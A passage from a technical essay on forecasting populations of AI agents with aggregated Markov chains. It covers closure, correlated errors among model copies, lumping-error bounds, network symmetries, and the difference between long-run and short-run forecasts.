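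A simple learning rule shows how specialisation breaks closure. Suppose each agent either plans or writes code at every step, and doing either makes it more likely to do the same again. An agent that has planned a times in t steps plans next with probability (a + 1)/(t + 2), so every agent starts with probability 1/2. After two steps, an agent that planned both times plans again with probability 3/4, while an agent that wrote code and then planned does so with probability 1/2. Both count as planners at step two, so the number of planners does not have closed dynamics.

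In a large population, about half the agents plan at every step, even as individual agents drift apart until some almost always plan and others almost never do. A dashboard of the share of planners would not show this change. If an operator then shut down the agents that were planning at that moment, most of those left would be agents that usually code, and the share planning would fall well below half. Counting the agents by how often each has planned gives a closed description, but adds one class per step.

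Most learning leaves no such record. Training that continues during deployment may change billions of a model's weights, which is far too many to count agents by. The forecaster can measure the response at intervals and treat it as fixed in between, but this is reasonable only if the response changes little between measurements.

Where the forecaster looks for differences also matters. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that worked and chatted over several months. In early April, the texts they wrote on their own were hard to tell apart statistically. By mid-May they were much easier to tell apart, and some of the difference lasted through June. The agents' messages in their shared chat stayed nearly indistinguishable throughout, so an operator who monitored only the chat would have missed the change. The six agents ran on models from several companies, so their histories may not be the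 only cause.

Changing the model can alter a population-level result even when the prompt stays the same. In one of Itkin's simulations, households' decisions about how much to work and spend determine unemployment and inflation. Itkin fitted a simple rule to DeepSeek's decisions and ran the economy with it. The correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.43 when the model answered directly and −0.73 when it reasoned first. With another reasoning prompt, the correlation was −0.67 for one DeepSeek model and −0.78 and −0.84 for related models. Alisch and colleagues found that changing the model can also change the network. Their agents had more contacts and kept more of them when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Qwen.

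If all the agents upgrade at once, the forecaster can add the current version to the macro-variable. If they upgrade one at a time, the forecaster must count the agents in each combination of version and option, since an A user on the old version may be more likely to switch options than one on the new version. With two versions and two options, each agent has only four states, so the count vectors for 100 agents are still manageable. However, the forecaster must measure each version's response separately, and if the influence of one agent on another depends on both their versions, each pairing of versions needs its own measurement too.

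### Errors that copies share

Geiger and colleagues assumed in their proof that agents choose independently given the current state. Copies of one model come close to this, but only if the state includes the task they are working on. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.5 million estimates by 15 models of quantities that can only be guessed. After subtracting a model's average error on a question, the errors of two copies were almost uncorrelated. Across questions, the correlation was 0.906, because the copies tended to err in the same direction on each question.

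A team of N agents with a correlation of ρ is equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. Thirty copies with a correlation of 0.906 are therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error of a single agent by a median of 1.7 per cent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent if the copies had been right on average for each question.

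In a population forecast, shared errors mainly affect the spread. Suppose 100 copies of an agent face the same task at each step, and the task is equally likely to be of two kinds. Each copy picks option A with probability 0.9 on the first kind and 0.1 on the second. A forecaster who knows only the average probability of 0.5, and treats the copies as independent, would expect 50 users of A, give or take 5. That mean is correct, but the actual number will be about 90 or about 10, and almost never near 50.

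Whether this breaks closure depends, as with server load, on whether the shared input carries over from one step to the next. If each step brings a new task chosen independently of the past, the number of users can still be a Markov chain, but the forecaster can't calculate its transition probabilities by treating the agents as independent. If a task lasts for several steps, the forecaster has to add the kind of task to the macro-variable. If nobody can sort the tasks into kinds beforehand, the forecaster can at least run several copies of an agent on the same task and measure how often they agree.

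Shared errors are especially harmful where one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. In an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4 and 37.2 per cent of their missions. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together on 14.6 per cent of missions, but they did so on 36.3 per cent. The same correlation appeared when the agents worked in parallel and never saw each other's output, so it doesn't require one agent to pass its mistake to the other.

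Copies of a more accurate model still make correlated errors. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested how well models judge what their teammates are trying to do. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11 per cent of the time. The chance that three copies all misjudged the same teammate fell much less, from 16 to 9 per cent. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4 to 0.15 per cent.

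Whether shared errors hurt depends on how the system uses the agents. Beaumaster and Schrater give an example with two beliefs, each wrong with probability 0.2. If a task fails only when both are wrong, fully shared errors raise the failure rate from 4 to 20 per cent. If it fails when either is wrong, they lower the rate from 36 to 20 per cent, because the errors now occur together. The mean number of wrong agents is the same whether or not errors are shared, so a deployer needs the whole distribution to forecast system failures.

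Mixing models helps somewhat. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation between different models was 0.591, which makes thirty agents equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement within teams by 93 per cent but left the shared error almost unchanged. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that agents often succeed and fail together more when they debate or pass answers along a chain than when they work separately, and that the size of this effect depends on the kind of question.

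*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. Let σ² be the variance of the error in the evidence all the agents share, ν² the variance of each agent's error in reading it, and γ the correlation between two agents' reading errors. As the number of agents grows, the variance of their average error approaches σ² + γν² instead of zero. Adding agents therefore makes a population's average more predictable only up to a point, beyond which the forecaster learns more from looking at the task than from adding copies.

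### Combining the repairs

A real deployment may need several of these repairs at once, which multiplies the number of aggregate states. Suppose 1,000 agents run on two models, fall into ten classes by number of contacts, and remember the last three options they saw. If the agents are evenly divided, there are 20 groups of 50. With two options, each agent has eight possible memory states, so each group has about 260 million possible count vectors and the whole population has about 10^168. The number of users alone has 1,001 possible values.

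The number of response measurements grows in the same way. Baumann and Starnini needed two million queries for one post and one model, without memory. They propose adding variables one at a time, for example the persona first and then the history, until the forecasts agree with full simulations of the agents. A modeller can then leave out a variable that makes little difference to the forecast, even if the description is not exactly closed without it.

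## Bounding the error when closure is only approximate

Leaving a variable out of the macro-variable introduces error into the forecasts. For a transient forecast, the forecaster can bound that error in advance by comparing single-step probabilities, even if nobody can run the full chain.

### Lumping error

Take two micro-states x and y in the same block, and another block D. If the macro-variable is closed, p(x, D) and p(y, D) are equal. Alves, Saporito and Carvalho (2024), in *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains*, call the difference

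p(x, D) − p(y, D)

the *lumping error*, and call a chain ε-lumpable if no such difference is larger than ε. For a whole partition, the lumping error is the largest of these differences. Their chains move at random between possible evolutionary trees, and biologists often record only whether the current tree groups certain species together. This yes-or-no variable is not closed, but in simulations its record mostly resembled that of a two-state Markov chain, with a few clear departures.

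The lumping error has to cover every pair of micro-states in a block. If 21 kinds of agent adopt an option with probabilities 0.10, 0.11 and so on up to 0.30, each kind differs from the next by only 0.01, but putting them all in one block gives a lumping error of 0.20. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, warn about a looser definition of similar states in the literature. Under that definition, two similar states can differ by as much as 1 in their probability of reaching a goal within two steps, however small ε is.

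Differences can also add up over several target blocks. In the two communities of 50 copying agents, the number of users rises from 50 with probability 0.255 after an even split and 0.005 after a divided start. It falls with the same probabilities, so the chance that it changes is 0.51 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The lumping error for this pair is 0.25, but the *total variation distance* is 0.50. This distance is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

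### Choosing the within-block weights

If a macro-variable is not closed, the macro chain's transition matrix M = UPV depends on the within-block weights, and so do its forecasts.

For the three copying agents with one link cut, weighting the micro-states equally gives a macro chain that takes 3 steps on average to reach consensus when one agent starts with A. But if that agent is agent 2 or 3, the true mean is 4 steps. The forecast becomes correct if the micro-states in which agent 1 differs from the other two, which occur only at the start, are given zero weight.

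**Equal weights** need no data and keep the calculation simple. They are right if the chain meets Buchholz's column condition and the starting probability is spread evenly within each block. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) uses equal weights to replace the 2^N equations for N two-state agents with about N³. For 100 agents, that is about a million equations instead of about 10^30.

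**Observed weights** are the shares of time that real runs spend in each micro-state of a block. The forecaster can use them without listing the micro-states, because counting how often a log goes from 30 users to 31 already averages over the micro-states in the proportions that occurred. These weights suit a deployment that resembles the logged one. They can be wrong after an intervention or when a run starts in an unusual state, and they are unreliable for blocks that the runs rarely visited.

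**Stationary weights** are the proportions in which the micro-states of a block occur in the long run. They are right for a population that has run for a long time, and they give the macro chain the correct stationary distribution over blocks however large the lumping error is. But computing them requires the stationary distribution of the full chain, which the forecaster was usually trying to avoid computing. In a population that ends in consensus, they are also undefined for every block that the population leaves permanently.

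Michel and Siegle, in *Markov Chain Aggregation with Error Bounds on Transient Distributions*, use a substitute called proportional weights, which needs less computation. They make all micro-states equally likely, run the full chain for one step, and use the resulting proportions within each block as the weights. In their longer 2024 paper's experiments, neither proportional nor equal weights were always better. On a model of gene expression, proportional weights gave much smaller errors with one method of forming the blocks and made no difference with another. On a model of a mobile phone network, equal weights did better.

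### How fast the error can grow

Let δ be the *one-step error*, the largest total variation distance between the true probabilities of the next block from any micro-state and the probabilities that M gives for its block. Let e_k be the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities of the blocks after k steps. Two things contribute to the error at the next step:

- The forecast was already off by e_k. Applying M to two distributions never moves them further apart, so this part does not grow.
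- M uses averaged probabilities in place of those of the actual micro-state, which adds at most δ.

If the forecaster knows the starting block, the error after k steps is therefore at most kδ.

The inherited part often shrinks. Let c be the largest total variation distance between two rows of M. Each step multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most c, so

e_{k+1} ≤ c·e_k + δ, and therefore e_k ≤ δ(1 − c^k)/(1 − c).

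If c is less than 1, the influence of the macro chain's past states fades over time. Earlier errors therefore shrink as new ones are added, and the total error never exceeds δ/(1 − c).

Suppose a dashboard shows only whether most agents use A (block 1) or B (block 2). The system leaves block 1 with probability 0.10 or 0.12 per step, depending on the micro-state, and the forecaster models this as 0.11. It leaves block 2 with probability 0.05 from every micro-state. The lumping error is 0.02 and the one-step error is 0.01. The rows of M are (0.89, 0.11) and (0.05, 0.95), so c = 0.89 − 0.05 = 0.84.

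The last column of the table gives the largest error that can actually occur in the probability of being in block 1. This error occurs when the population starts in block 1 and has a 0.10 probability of leaving it at every step.

| Steps | Linear bound, kδ | Bound with forgetting | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0364 | 0.0291 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0516 | 0.0318 |
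| 50 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.0209 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.0625 | 0.0208 |

The linear bound is useful for ten steps but not for 200. The other bound levels off at 0.01/0.16 = 0.0625, about twice the largest error at any horizon. It still overestimates the error because it adds 0.01 at every step, although the model is wrong only while the population is in block 1.

Many head counts have c = 1. If only one agent can change at a time, a population with no users and one with 100 users cannot reach the same block in one step, so their rows do not overlap. The forecaster can then compare the rows of M^n for some n > 1. If the largest distance between them is c_n, the error at the end of each run of n steps stays below nδ/(1 − c_n). If c_n is still close to 1, a small one-step error doesn't guarantee an accurate long-run forecast.

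Michel (2025), in *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains*, proves a similar result for continuous time:

rate of growth of the error ≤ one-step error − K × (present error).

Here the one-step error is a rate, and K is a lower limit on the *curvature* of the full chain. The curvature is the rate at which two copies of the chain, started from different distributions, approach each other. With total variation distance, the curvature is never negative, and if it is positive, the error bound is tighter than the linear one.

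Michel's result also covers the *Wasserstein distance*, which accounts for how far the forecast misplaces probability. If the forecast gives 51 users probability 1 and there are certain to be 50, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is also 1, but here it means one agent is out of place, which a deployer might not mind. If each agent switches option at random at rate 1, an agent whose option differs between two copies of the population comes to agree at rate 2, so K = 2. A model that misplaces at most four agents per unit of time would then never be off by more than two agents.

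However, the curvature can be negative under this distance, and the bound then grows exponentially. Michel found this in several models from the literature, including one whose true error levelled off. The bound is likely to have the same problem for a group that strongly follows its majority, because two populations just on either side of an even split move towards opposite outcomes.

### Forecasts about a whole record

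Deployers also ask whether something will happen within a given time, which depends on every step up to then. Bian and Abate give a bound for such questions. Suppose that from any two micro-states of the same block, the probabilities of the next block are within a total variation distance of ε. One can then run two copies side by side so that they move to the same block with probability at least 1 − ε at every step. They produce the same record of blocks for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k, so the probabilities of any event in that record differ by at most

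1 − (1 − ε)^k.

This bound is at most kε and never exceeds 1. Bian and Abate prove that it is tight, meaning that no smaller bound holds for all chains.

In the two-block example, ε is 0.02 for two runs that start from different micro-states of block 1. Over ten steps, their records can differ by at most 0.183. An observer who saw one record and guessed which micro-state it started from would be right at most 59 per cent of the time.

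The same argument applies when we compare the model with the real population, with ε = 0.01, so the error for any event in the first ten steps is at most 0.096. For example, the model gives a probability of 0.688 that the population leaves block 1 within ten steps, and the true value is between 0.651 and 0.722.

*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives a different bound for events with no deadline. The error in the probability of ever reaching a goal is at most ε times the expected number of steps, and the paper shows that this bound is tight too. The 1,000 copying agents, 300 of which start out using A, need about 610,000 steps on average to reach consensus. Even if ε is one in a million, the bound would allow an error of 0.61 in the probability that they all end up using A.

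### Michel and Siegle's theorem

Michel and Siegle bound the error in the forecast for every micro-state. The macro chain starts from block probabilities π_0 and gives π_k = π_0M^k after k steps. The forecaster then splits each block's probability according to the weights, which gives π_kU. If p_k is the true distribution over micro-states, the theorem states that

‖π_kU − p_k‖ ≤ ‖π_0U − p_0‖ + Σ_j Σ_C π_j(C) τ(C), with j running from 0 to k − 1.

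The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values, which is twice the total variation distance and so cannot exceed 2. τ(C) is the sum of the absolute values in row C of MU − UP. It measures the difference between two predictions of one step from block C, one made by running the macro chain and then splitting the result, and the other by splitting first and then running the full chain. Replacing every τ(C) with the largest one gives a simpler bound that grows linearly with k.

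The proof has the same steps as before, except that the full chain P carries the old error forward. Summing over the micro-states in each block cannot increase the error, so half the bound also limits the error in the probability of any event that depends only on the macro-variable.

The term ‖π_0U − p_0‖ is the *initial error*, which arises if the weights do not match the way the population starts. The double sum is the *dynamic error*, which comes from using M for the later steps. In the earlier example of an agent with a hidden attitude, weights of 1/4 for "committed" and 3/4 for "wavering" make the dynamic error zero. If the agent starts out committed, the initial error is |1/4 − 1| + 3/4 = 1.5. Finding out the agent's attitude at the start would reduce this error, but a better macro chain would not.

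A small dynamic error therefore does not prove that a model is good. Michel and Siegle put all 10,201 states of a predator–prey model into a single block and got a dynamic error of only about 0.0092 per step. With equal weights, the one-block model always assigns every state the same probability, which is useful only if the population starts close to that distribution.

Michel and Siegle also prove that the bound is tight for one step. For any chain, partition and weights with a positive dynamic error, they construct an initial distribution for which the error after one step equals the simpler bound. This distribution puts all the probability in the block with the largest τ and splits it according to the weights. At later steps, errors may cancel, and the bound can be far above the true error.

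Michel and Siegle's bound can be positive even when the macro-variable is closed. In the same paper's three-state chain, where states 1 and 2 form a closed block, equal weights make the bound grow by 1/4 per step until it reaches its maximum of 2 after eight steps, although the forecasts for the blocks remain exact. The bound kδ is zero for this chain because it compares only the probabilities of moving between blocks. For the agent with the hidden attitude, the one-step error δ is 1/3 because a committed agent never returns to A at the next step, but Michel and Siegle's bound is zero if the agent starts with the one-to-three ratio. To forecast the macro-variable, a forecaster can calculate both bounds and use the smaller.

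### Why the bounds are often too high

All these bounds allow for the worst case at every step. In the two-block example, if the population is equally likely to be in either kind of micro-state whenever it is in block 1, the overestimates and underestimates cancel and the forecast is exact, but the bounds do not change. They also do not account for some errors shrinking as the population grows.

Bounds calculated before the blocks are known can be much looser. Michel and Siegle's algorithm groups states whose incoming probabilities agree within a chosen tolerance, and they use that tolerance to bound the one-step error in advance. The bound is the tolerance multiplied by the number of blocks and by roughly the ratio of the largest block to the smallest. On the mobile network model, with 123 blocks, the bound was 947, while the measured error was about 0.057. It is better to form the blocks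 first and then calculate the error directly.

Michel and Siegle reduced a model of two computer clusters from 15,540 states to 2,537 blocks, with an error of 0.0022 per step. This is a good reduction, but after about 900 steps the linear bound kδ reaches 2, the maximum possible distance, and beyond that it gives no information. If a deployment takes 10,000 steps in a week, keeping the bound below 0.05 all week requires a one-step error of at most 0.000005. Response probabilities measured with a standard error of 0.01 are far too imprecise to establish this.

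With two communities, the micro-states with 50 users are 0.50 apart, so any single set of probabilities is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. The linear bound therefore reaches 1 after four steps and stops being informative, so the forecaster has to go back to counting each community separately.

### Networks without exact symmetry

It is not always clear which groups of agents to count separately. Large random networks almost never have exact symmetries, so grouping micro-states that differ only by swaps of interchangeable agents leaves nearly every micro-state in its own block. In *Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks* (2025), the modeller chooses the groups of agents to count, while in *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries*, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues derive them from the network itself.

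One way to group agents is to compare their neighbourhoods up to a chosen depth d. An agent's neighbourhood contains every agent within d links of it, together with the links among them. Two agents are in the same class if their neighbourhoods can be matched agent for agent so that all the links agree and the two agents correspond to each other. The macro-variable is the number of agents of each class in each state.

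Take five agents in a line, numbered 1 to 5, each with two options:

| Depth | Classes of agents | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all five together | 6 |
| 1 | {1, 5} and {2, 3, 4} | 12 |
| 2 or more | {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {3} | 18 |

Greater depth can split classes but never merges them. To measure what the lumping loses, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues turn the macro chain back into a chain on micro-states. The probability of moving from x to y becomes P̂(x, y) = M(C, D)·w(y), where C and D are the blocks of x and y, and w(y) is the stationary weight of y within its block. They then calculate the *Kullback–Leibler divergence rate*

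Σ_x π(x) Σ_y P(x, y) log[P(x, y)/P̂(x, y)],

where π is the stationary distribution of the full chain. The rate is the average amount of information lost per step. They prove that it never rises as the depth increases, and in fact it never rises when any partition of any Markov chain is refined, provided that the weights are stationary.

This guarantee fails when the macro chain is turned back into micro-states using the transition probabilities instead of stationary weights. In an eight-state example, refining two blocks into four raised the divergence from 0.0019 to 0.031. But this divergence is zero whenever the macro-variable is closed, while the divergence with stationary weights may not be. A forecaster can use stationary weights to track the improvement with depth and transition probabilities to check for exact closure.

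The divergence rate also limits forecast errors. If a population starts from its stationary distribution, Pinsker's inequality implies that the forecast probability of any event in the first k steps is off by at most √(kD/2), where D is the divergence rate in natural logarithms. With D = 0.0002, the error is at most 0.1 over the first 100 steps.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues tested the method with an epidemic model on three kinds of random network, each with ten agents. The divergence fell steeply within the first few depths, but so did the saving in states. On a network with no symmetry, a large enough depth puts every agent in its own class, which makes the lumping exact but leaves the number of states unchanged.

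They also state that the partition is exact once the depth reaches the network's diameter, the largest number of links between any two agents. The line of five is a counterexample. Its diameter is 4, but the classes stop changing at depth 2. Suppose the agents copy one another. If only agents 1 and 2 use A, the number of users rises with probability 1/8, because only agent 3 can be converted. If only agents 1 and 4 use A, it rises with probability 3/8. These two micro-states are in the same block at every depth, since each has one user at an end, one in the class {2, 4} and none in the middle. The line's only true symmetry reverses all of it, but the method also lets agents 2 and 4 swap while the ends stay fixed. The forecaster therefore still has to calculate the lumping error after the classes stop splitting.

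## Deciding which forecasts an aggregate model can support

A macro chain's long-run forecast can be exact even when its forecast for next week is wrong. The chain can also give the correct odds of each option winning even if its estimate of how long the contest takes is wrong. A forecaster should therefore ask which forecast the deployer needs before rejecting a macro-variable because its lumping error is large.

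### The long-run share comes out right by construction

Take any chain with a unique stationary distribution π, and any partition, closed or not. Let π(C) be the total stationary probability of block C. Stationary weights give each micro-state x in C the weight π(x)/π(C), so the macro chain moves from C to D with probability M(C, D) = Σ_{x in C} π(x) p(x, D)/π(C). If the macro chain starts from the probabilities π(C), then after one step the probability of block D is

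Σ_C π(C) M(C, D) = Σ_C Σ_{x in C} π(x) p(x, D)

= Σ_x π(x) p(x, D)

= π(D).

The first line cancels π(C), the second merges the two sums, and the third holds because π is stationary for the full chain. The macro chain therefore has the correct long-run distribution over blocks. The proof does not assume lumpability. Chakraborty proves the corresponding result for strongly lumpable chains, where the weights make no difference.

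Fitting a macro chain to a long log produces these weights automatically. The number of exits from each block in the log equals the number of entries, give or take one, so the fitted chain's long-run shares must match the shares in the log. This happens even when the macro-variable is far from closed, so a good long-run fit is not evidence of closure. For example, in a chain fitted to the record of the earlier agent, which follows a fixed rota of two steps on A and two on B, every step is a fair coin flip. The chain correctly predicts that the agent spends half its time on A, although the agent's next option is never random.

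Itkin applies a similar filter before using any aggregate pattern to validate a simplified model. He rejects the pattern if agents following a rule with no behavioural content also produce it. One example comes from EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households run on a language model. Its reproduction of Okun's law, the tendency of unemployment to rise when output falls, is often cited in its favour. Itkin found that the relation followed from the simulation's accounting and would have appeared whatever the households decided. The link between unemployment and inflation passed the filter.

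### A three-state chain with two sets of weights

Michel and Siegle give a small chain that separates short-run from long-run accuracy:

| Now | State 1 next | State 2 next | State 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| State 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| State 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

States 1 and 2 form one block and state 3 forms another. The chain moves to state 3 with probability 1/2 from state 1 but 1/4 from state 2, so the partition is not closed. Every column of the transition matrix adds up to 1, so all three states are equally likely in the long run, and the stationary weights for the first block are 1/2 and 1/2. The next table gives the probability of being in state 3, and includes a second macro chain that uses weights of 3/4 and 1/4 instead.

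| Steps | True, from state 1 | True, from state 2 | Macro chain, equal weights | Macro chain, weights 3/4 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.328 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.334 | 0.371 |
| Long run | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/19, about 0.368 |

For a population that starts in state 1, the unequal weights give the better forecast for the first step, but their error never goes away. The forecast with equal weights is off by 0.125 at the first step and then converges to the right answer. But to choose equal weights, the forecaster had to know that states 1 and 2 are equally common in the long run. The forecaster can work this out from the column sums in this chain, but there is usually no such easy method for a population of agents.

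Michel and Siegle use the same example to show that the one-step error does not bound the long-run error. They measure both errors as sums of absolute differences over micro-states. With equal weights, the one-step error is 1/4 and the long-run error is zero. With the unequal weights, the one-step error is 11/32 (0.344) and the long-run error is 20/57 (0.351). Most of that long-run error comes from how the model splits the first block between states 1 and 2. The long-run probability of state 3 is off by only 2/57 (0.035).

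The one-step error limits how much the model's long-run distribution would change if the full chain ran for one more step. But in a slow chain, a distribution that barely changes in one step can still be far from the stationary one. Suppose a population moves from an A majority to a B majority with probability 0.001 per step, and back with the same probability. In the long run it has a B majority half the time. A model that uses 0.002 for the first probability is wrong by only 0.001 per step, but it predicts a B majority two thirds of the time.

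### Who wins and when

When a population ends in consensus, the long-run question is which option wins. The example of the three copying agents shows how this differs from the question of when consensus is reached. One agent starts with A and the other two start with B. In one case all three are connected, and in the other the link between agents 2 and 3 is cut.

| Network and lone A user | A wins | Mean steps to consensus | Undecided after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
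|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connected, any agent | 1/3 | 3 | 67% | 13% | 2% |
| Link cut, agent 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 50% | 16% | 4% |
| Link cut, agent 2 or 3 | 1/3 | 4 | 75% | 24% | 6% |

If all three agents are connected, every split population has a 1/3 chance of reaching consensus at each step, so consensus takes 3 steps on average. With the link cut and agent 2 or 3 as the odd one out, the chance is 1/4 and the mean is 4 steps. If agent 1 is the odd one out, the chance of consensus at the next step is 1/2. Otherwise agent 2 or 3 becomes the odd one out and consensus takes another 4 steps on average, so the mean from the start is 1 + 4/2 = 3 steps.

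The number of A users is not closed on the cut network, but it still determines the odds of each outcome. It does not determine the time to consensus, and even the mean time can mislead a deployer who has a deadline. Agent 1 on the cut network has the same mean time to consensus as an agent on the full network, but the share of runs that reach consensus within one step is half on the cut network and a third on the full network.

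The odds agree because the expected number of A users never changes: whenever two linked agents disagree, each is equally likely to copy the other. The number of A users ends at 3 if A wins and 0 if it loses, so if A wins with probability q, the expected final number is 3q. This must equal the starting number, 1, so q = 1/3. The same argument gives the probability of 0.3 when A starts with 300 users among 1,000, on any connected network where copying is equally likely in both directions along each link.

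A small change in how agents meet can remove this property. *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks* (Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel) compares drawing a linked pair with drawing an agent and then one of its contacts for it to copy. Under the second rule, well-connected agents are copied more often than they copy, and the conserved quantity is an average that weights each agent by its number of contacts. In the cut network, agent 1 has two contacts and the others have one each. If only one agent uses A, then A wins with probability 2/4 if that agent is agent 1 and 1/4 if it is agent 2 or 3, so the number of users no longer determines the odds.

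Suchecki and his co-workers also simulated 1,000 agents with an average of eight contacts each, starting the better-connected half on one option. The average quickly moved towards that option when they drew the agent first, but stayed at an even split when they drew linked pairs. They add that the simple average is also not conserved when some agents never change their minds or some links work in only one direction.

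The time to consensus can also depend on which option wins. *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* gives formulas for the mean time to each consensus separately. For 1,000 fully connected copying agents with 300 starting on A, the mean is about 515,000 steps if B wins and 832,000 if A wins, so the overall mean of 610,000 describes neither case well.

### Learned agents need not conserve the average

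A language model's training does not ensure that an agent using A is as likely to switch to B as an agent using B is to switch to A. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) measured how often an agent moved towards the opinion of the agent it was talking to. In some settings where agents knew their neighbours' opinions, agents low on the opinion scale were more likely to move up than agents high on the scale were to move down. The two probabilities were closer in mixed neighbourhoods.

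In Flint and colleagues' naming game, GPT-4o agents with empty memories had no preference between the words in one pair, so a conserved average would give each word half the wins. In four increasingly large populations, one word won 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of the runs that reached consensus. The population size at which the winner became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In the larger populations where both words could still win, runs won by the weaker word took longer on average. For two pairs of words, large Llama populations often failed to reach consensus, so a forecaster cannot assume that either word will win.

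A simple calculation shows how population size can turn a slight tilt into near certainty. Suppose the number of A users changes by one at a time, and a fall is always r times as likely as a rise. From b users among N agents, A wins with probability

(1 − r^b)/(1 − r^N).

If r = 0.99 and 30 per cent start on A, the results are:

| Agents | A wins, no tilt | A wins, r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 41% |
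| 1,000 | 30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 30% | over 99.9% |

With 300 users among 1,000, the tilt changes the probability that the number of users falls at the next step from 0.210 to 0.208. This makes no practical difference to a forecast for the next hundred steps, but it reverses the forecast of the winner. An experimenter would need to observe about 160,000 changes of option to tell r = 0.99 from r = 1 with reasonable confidence. Forecasting the eventual outcome can therefore require far more precise measurements than forecasting the short term, even when the macro-variable is closed.

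Forecasts are also less reliable near a tipping point, where errors can grow from step to step instead of fading. Itkin bounds the error in a simplified model that follows a single path of the share. If each step multiplies the existing error by up to 1.2 and adds up to 0.001, the bound reaches 0.19 after 20 steps. A deployer who wants to forecast when a population will tip especially needs accurate response probabilities near the tipping point, but ordinary logs may contain few observations from there.

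### Populations that look settled

Some populations stay in one condition for so long that an observer takes it for the final one. Imagine a population that has a majority for either A or B, and a shared message board that is either quiet or in dispute. The majority can change only during a dispute:

| Now | A, quiet next | A, dispute next | B, quiet next | B, dispute next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
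| A, quiet | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A, dispute | 0.3 | 0.698 | 0 | 0.002 |
| B, quiet | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B, dispute | 0 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.699 |

In the long run, the board is in dispute half the time under either majority. An A majority therefore ends with probability 0.001 per step on average and a B majority with probability 0.0005, so the population has an A majority a third of the time. But if the population starts with an A majority, the probability that A is in the majority is still 91 per cent after 100 steps and 48 per cent after 1,000, and it takes several thousand steps to come close to one third. In 82 per cent of runs that start with an A majority and a quiet board, A keeps the majority throughout the first 200 steps.

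Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems they called *nearly decomposable*, in which the states fall into groups, with frequent moves inside each group and rare moves between them. We can treat each group as a separate system in the short run and describe it with a single variable in the long run. Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, describe the stages such a Markov chain goes through. The probabilities inside each group first settle into fixed proportions. The groups then slowly exchange probability while those proportions hold, until the whole chain reaches its stationary distribution.

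A macro-variable can also be usable for forecasting without being closed. The majority in the example is not closed, because the board's condition affects the chance of a change. But the effect of the board's initial condition fades within about ten steps, while a change of majority takes hundreds. A two-state macro chain with switching probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005 therefore forecasts the majority with an error that never exceeds about 0.002, whatever the board's initial condition. The linear bound from the one-step error would allow an error of 1 after 1,000 steps.

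The approximation requires the population to mix inside every group faster than it escapes from any group. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, and propose checking each group separately at a chosen time, by the probability that an agent has not left it and by how close the group's internal proportions are to their settled values. In a test on a model power network made of three similar parts, replacing one of them with a single variable hardly changed the behaviour of the rest, but replacing an arbitrarily chosen part of the network made the reduced model badly wrong. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, relates the approximation's accuracy to the strongest coupling between groups and to how tightly each group is coupled internally.

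A deployer can't assume that coupling is weak. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues found that weak coupling was common in models of evolution where organisms changed only by rare mutations, but hard to obtain when organisms also recombined their genes. A message board that every team of AI agents reads could have a similar effect to recombination, because it would let a change in one team spread to all the others at once.

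A population can also reach agreement quickly and still be far from its long-run distribution. Penafiel and Laxa (2026), in *Metastability and phase transition in a social network model with multiple opinions*, prove that strongly polarised actors in their model quickly form a consensus, and that this consensus is *metastable*, meaning it lasts a long time before it breaks down. They also prove that the model has a unique stationary distribution, which must be symmetric between opinions because the rules are the same for every opinion. With two opinions, the long-run forecast is therefore that each dominates for an equal share of the time, but anyone watching for a realistic period would probably see only one dominate.

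The deployer also cannot tell from a long calm when it will end. In the message-board example, the A majority lasts about 1,000 steps on average, but a tenth of such majorities end within about 105 steps and another tenth last more than 2,300. One that has already lasted 1,000 steps will last about 1,000 more on average. As with 200 identical answers to a query, 200 logged steps without a change are consistent with a probability of change of up to 1.5 per cent per step, so the mean wait could be 67 steps or a million.

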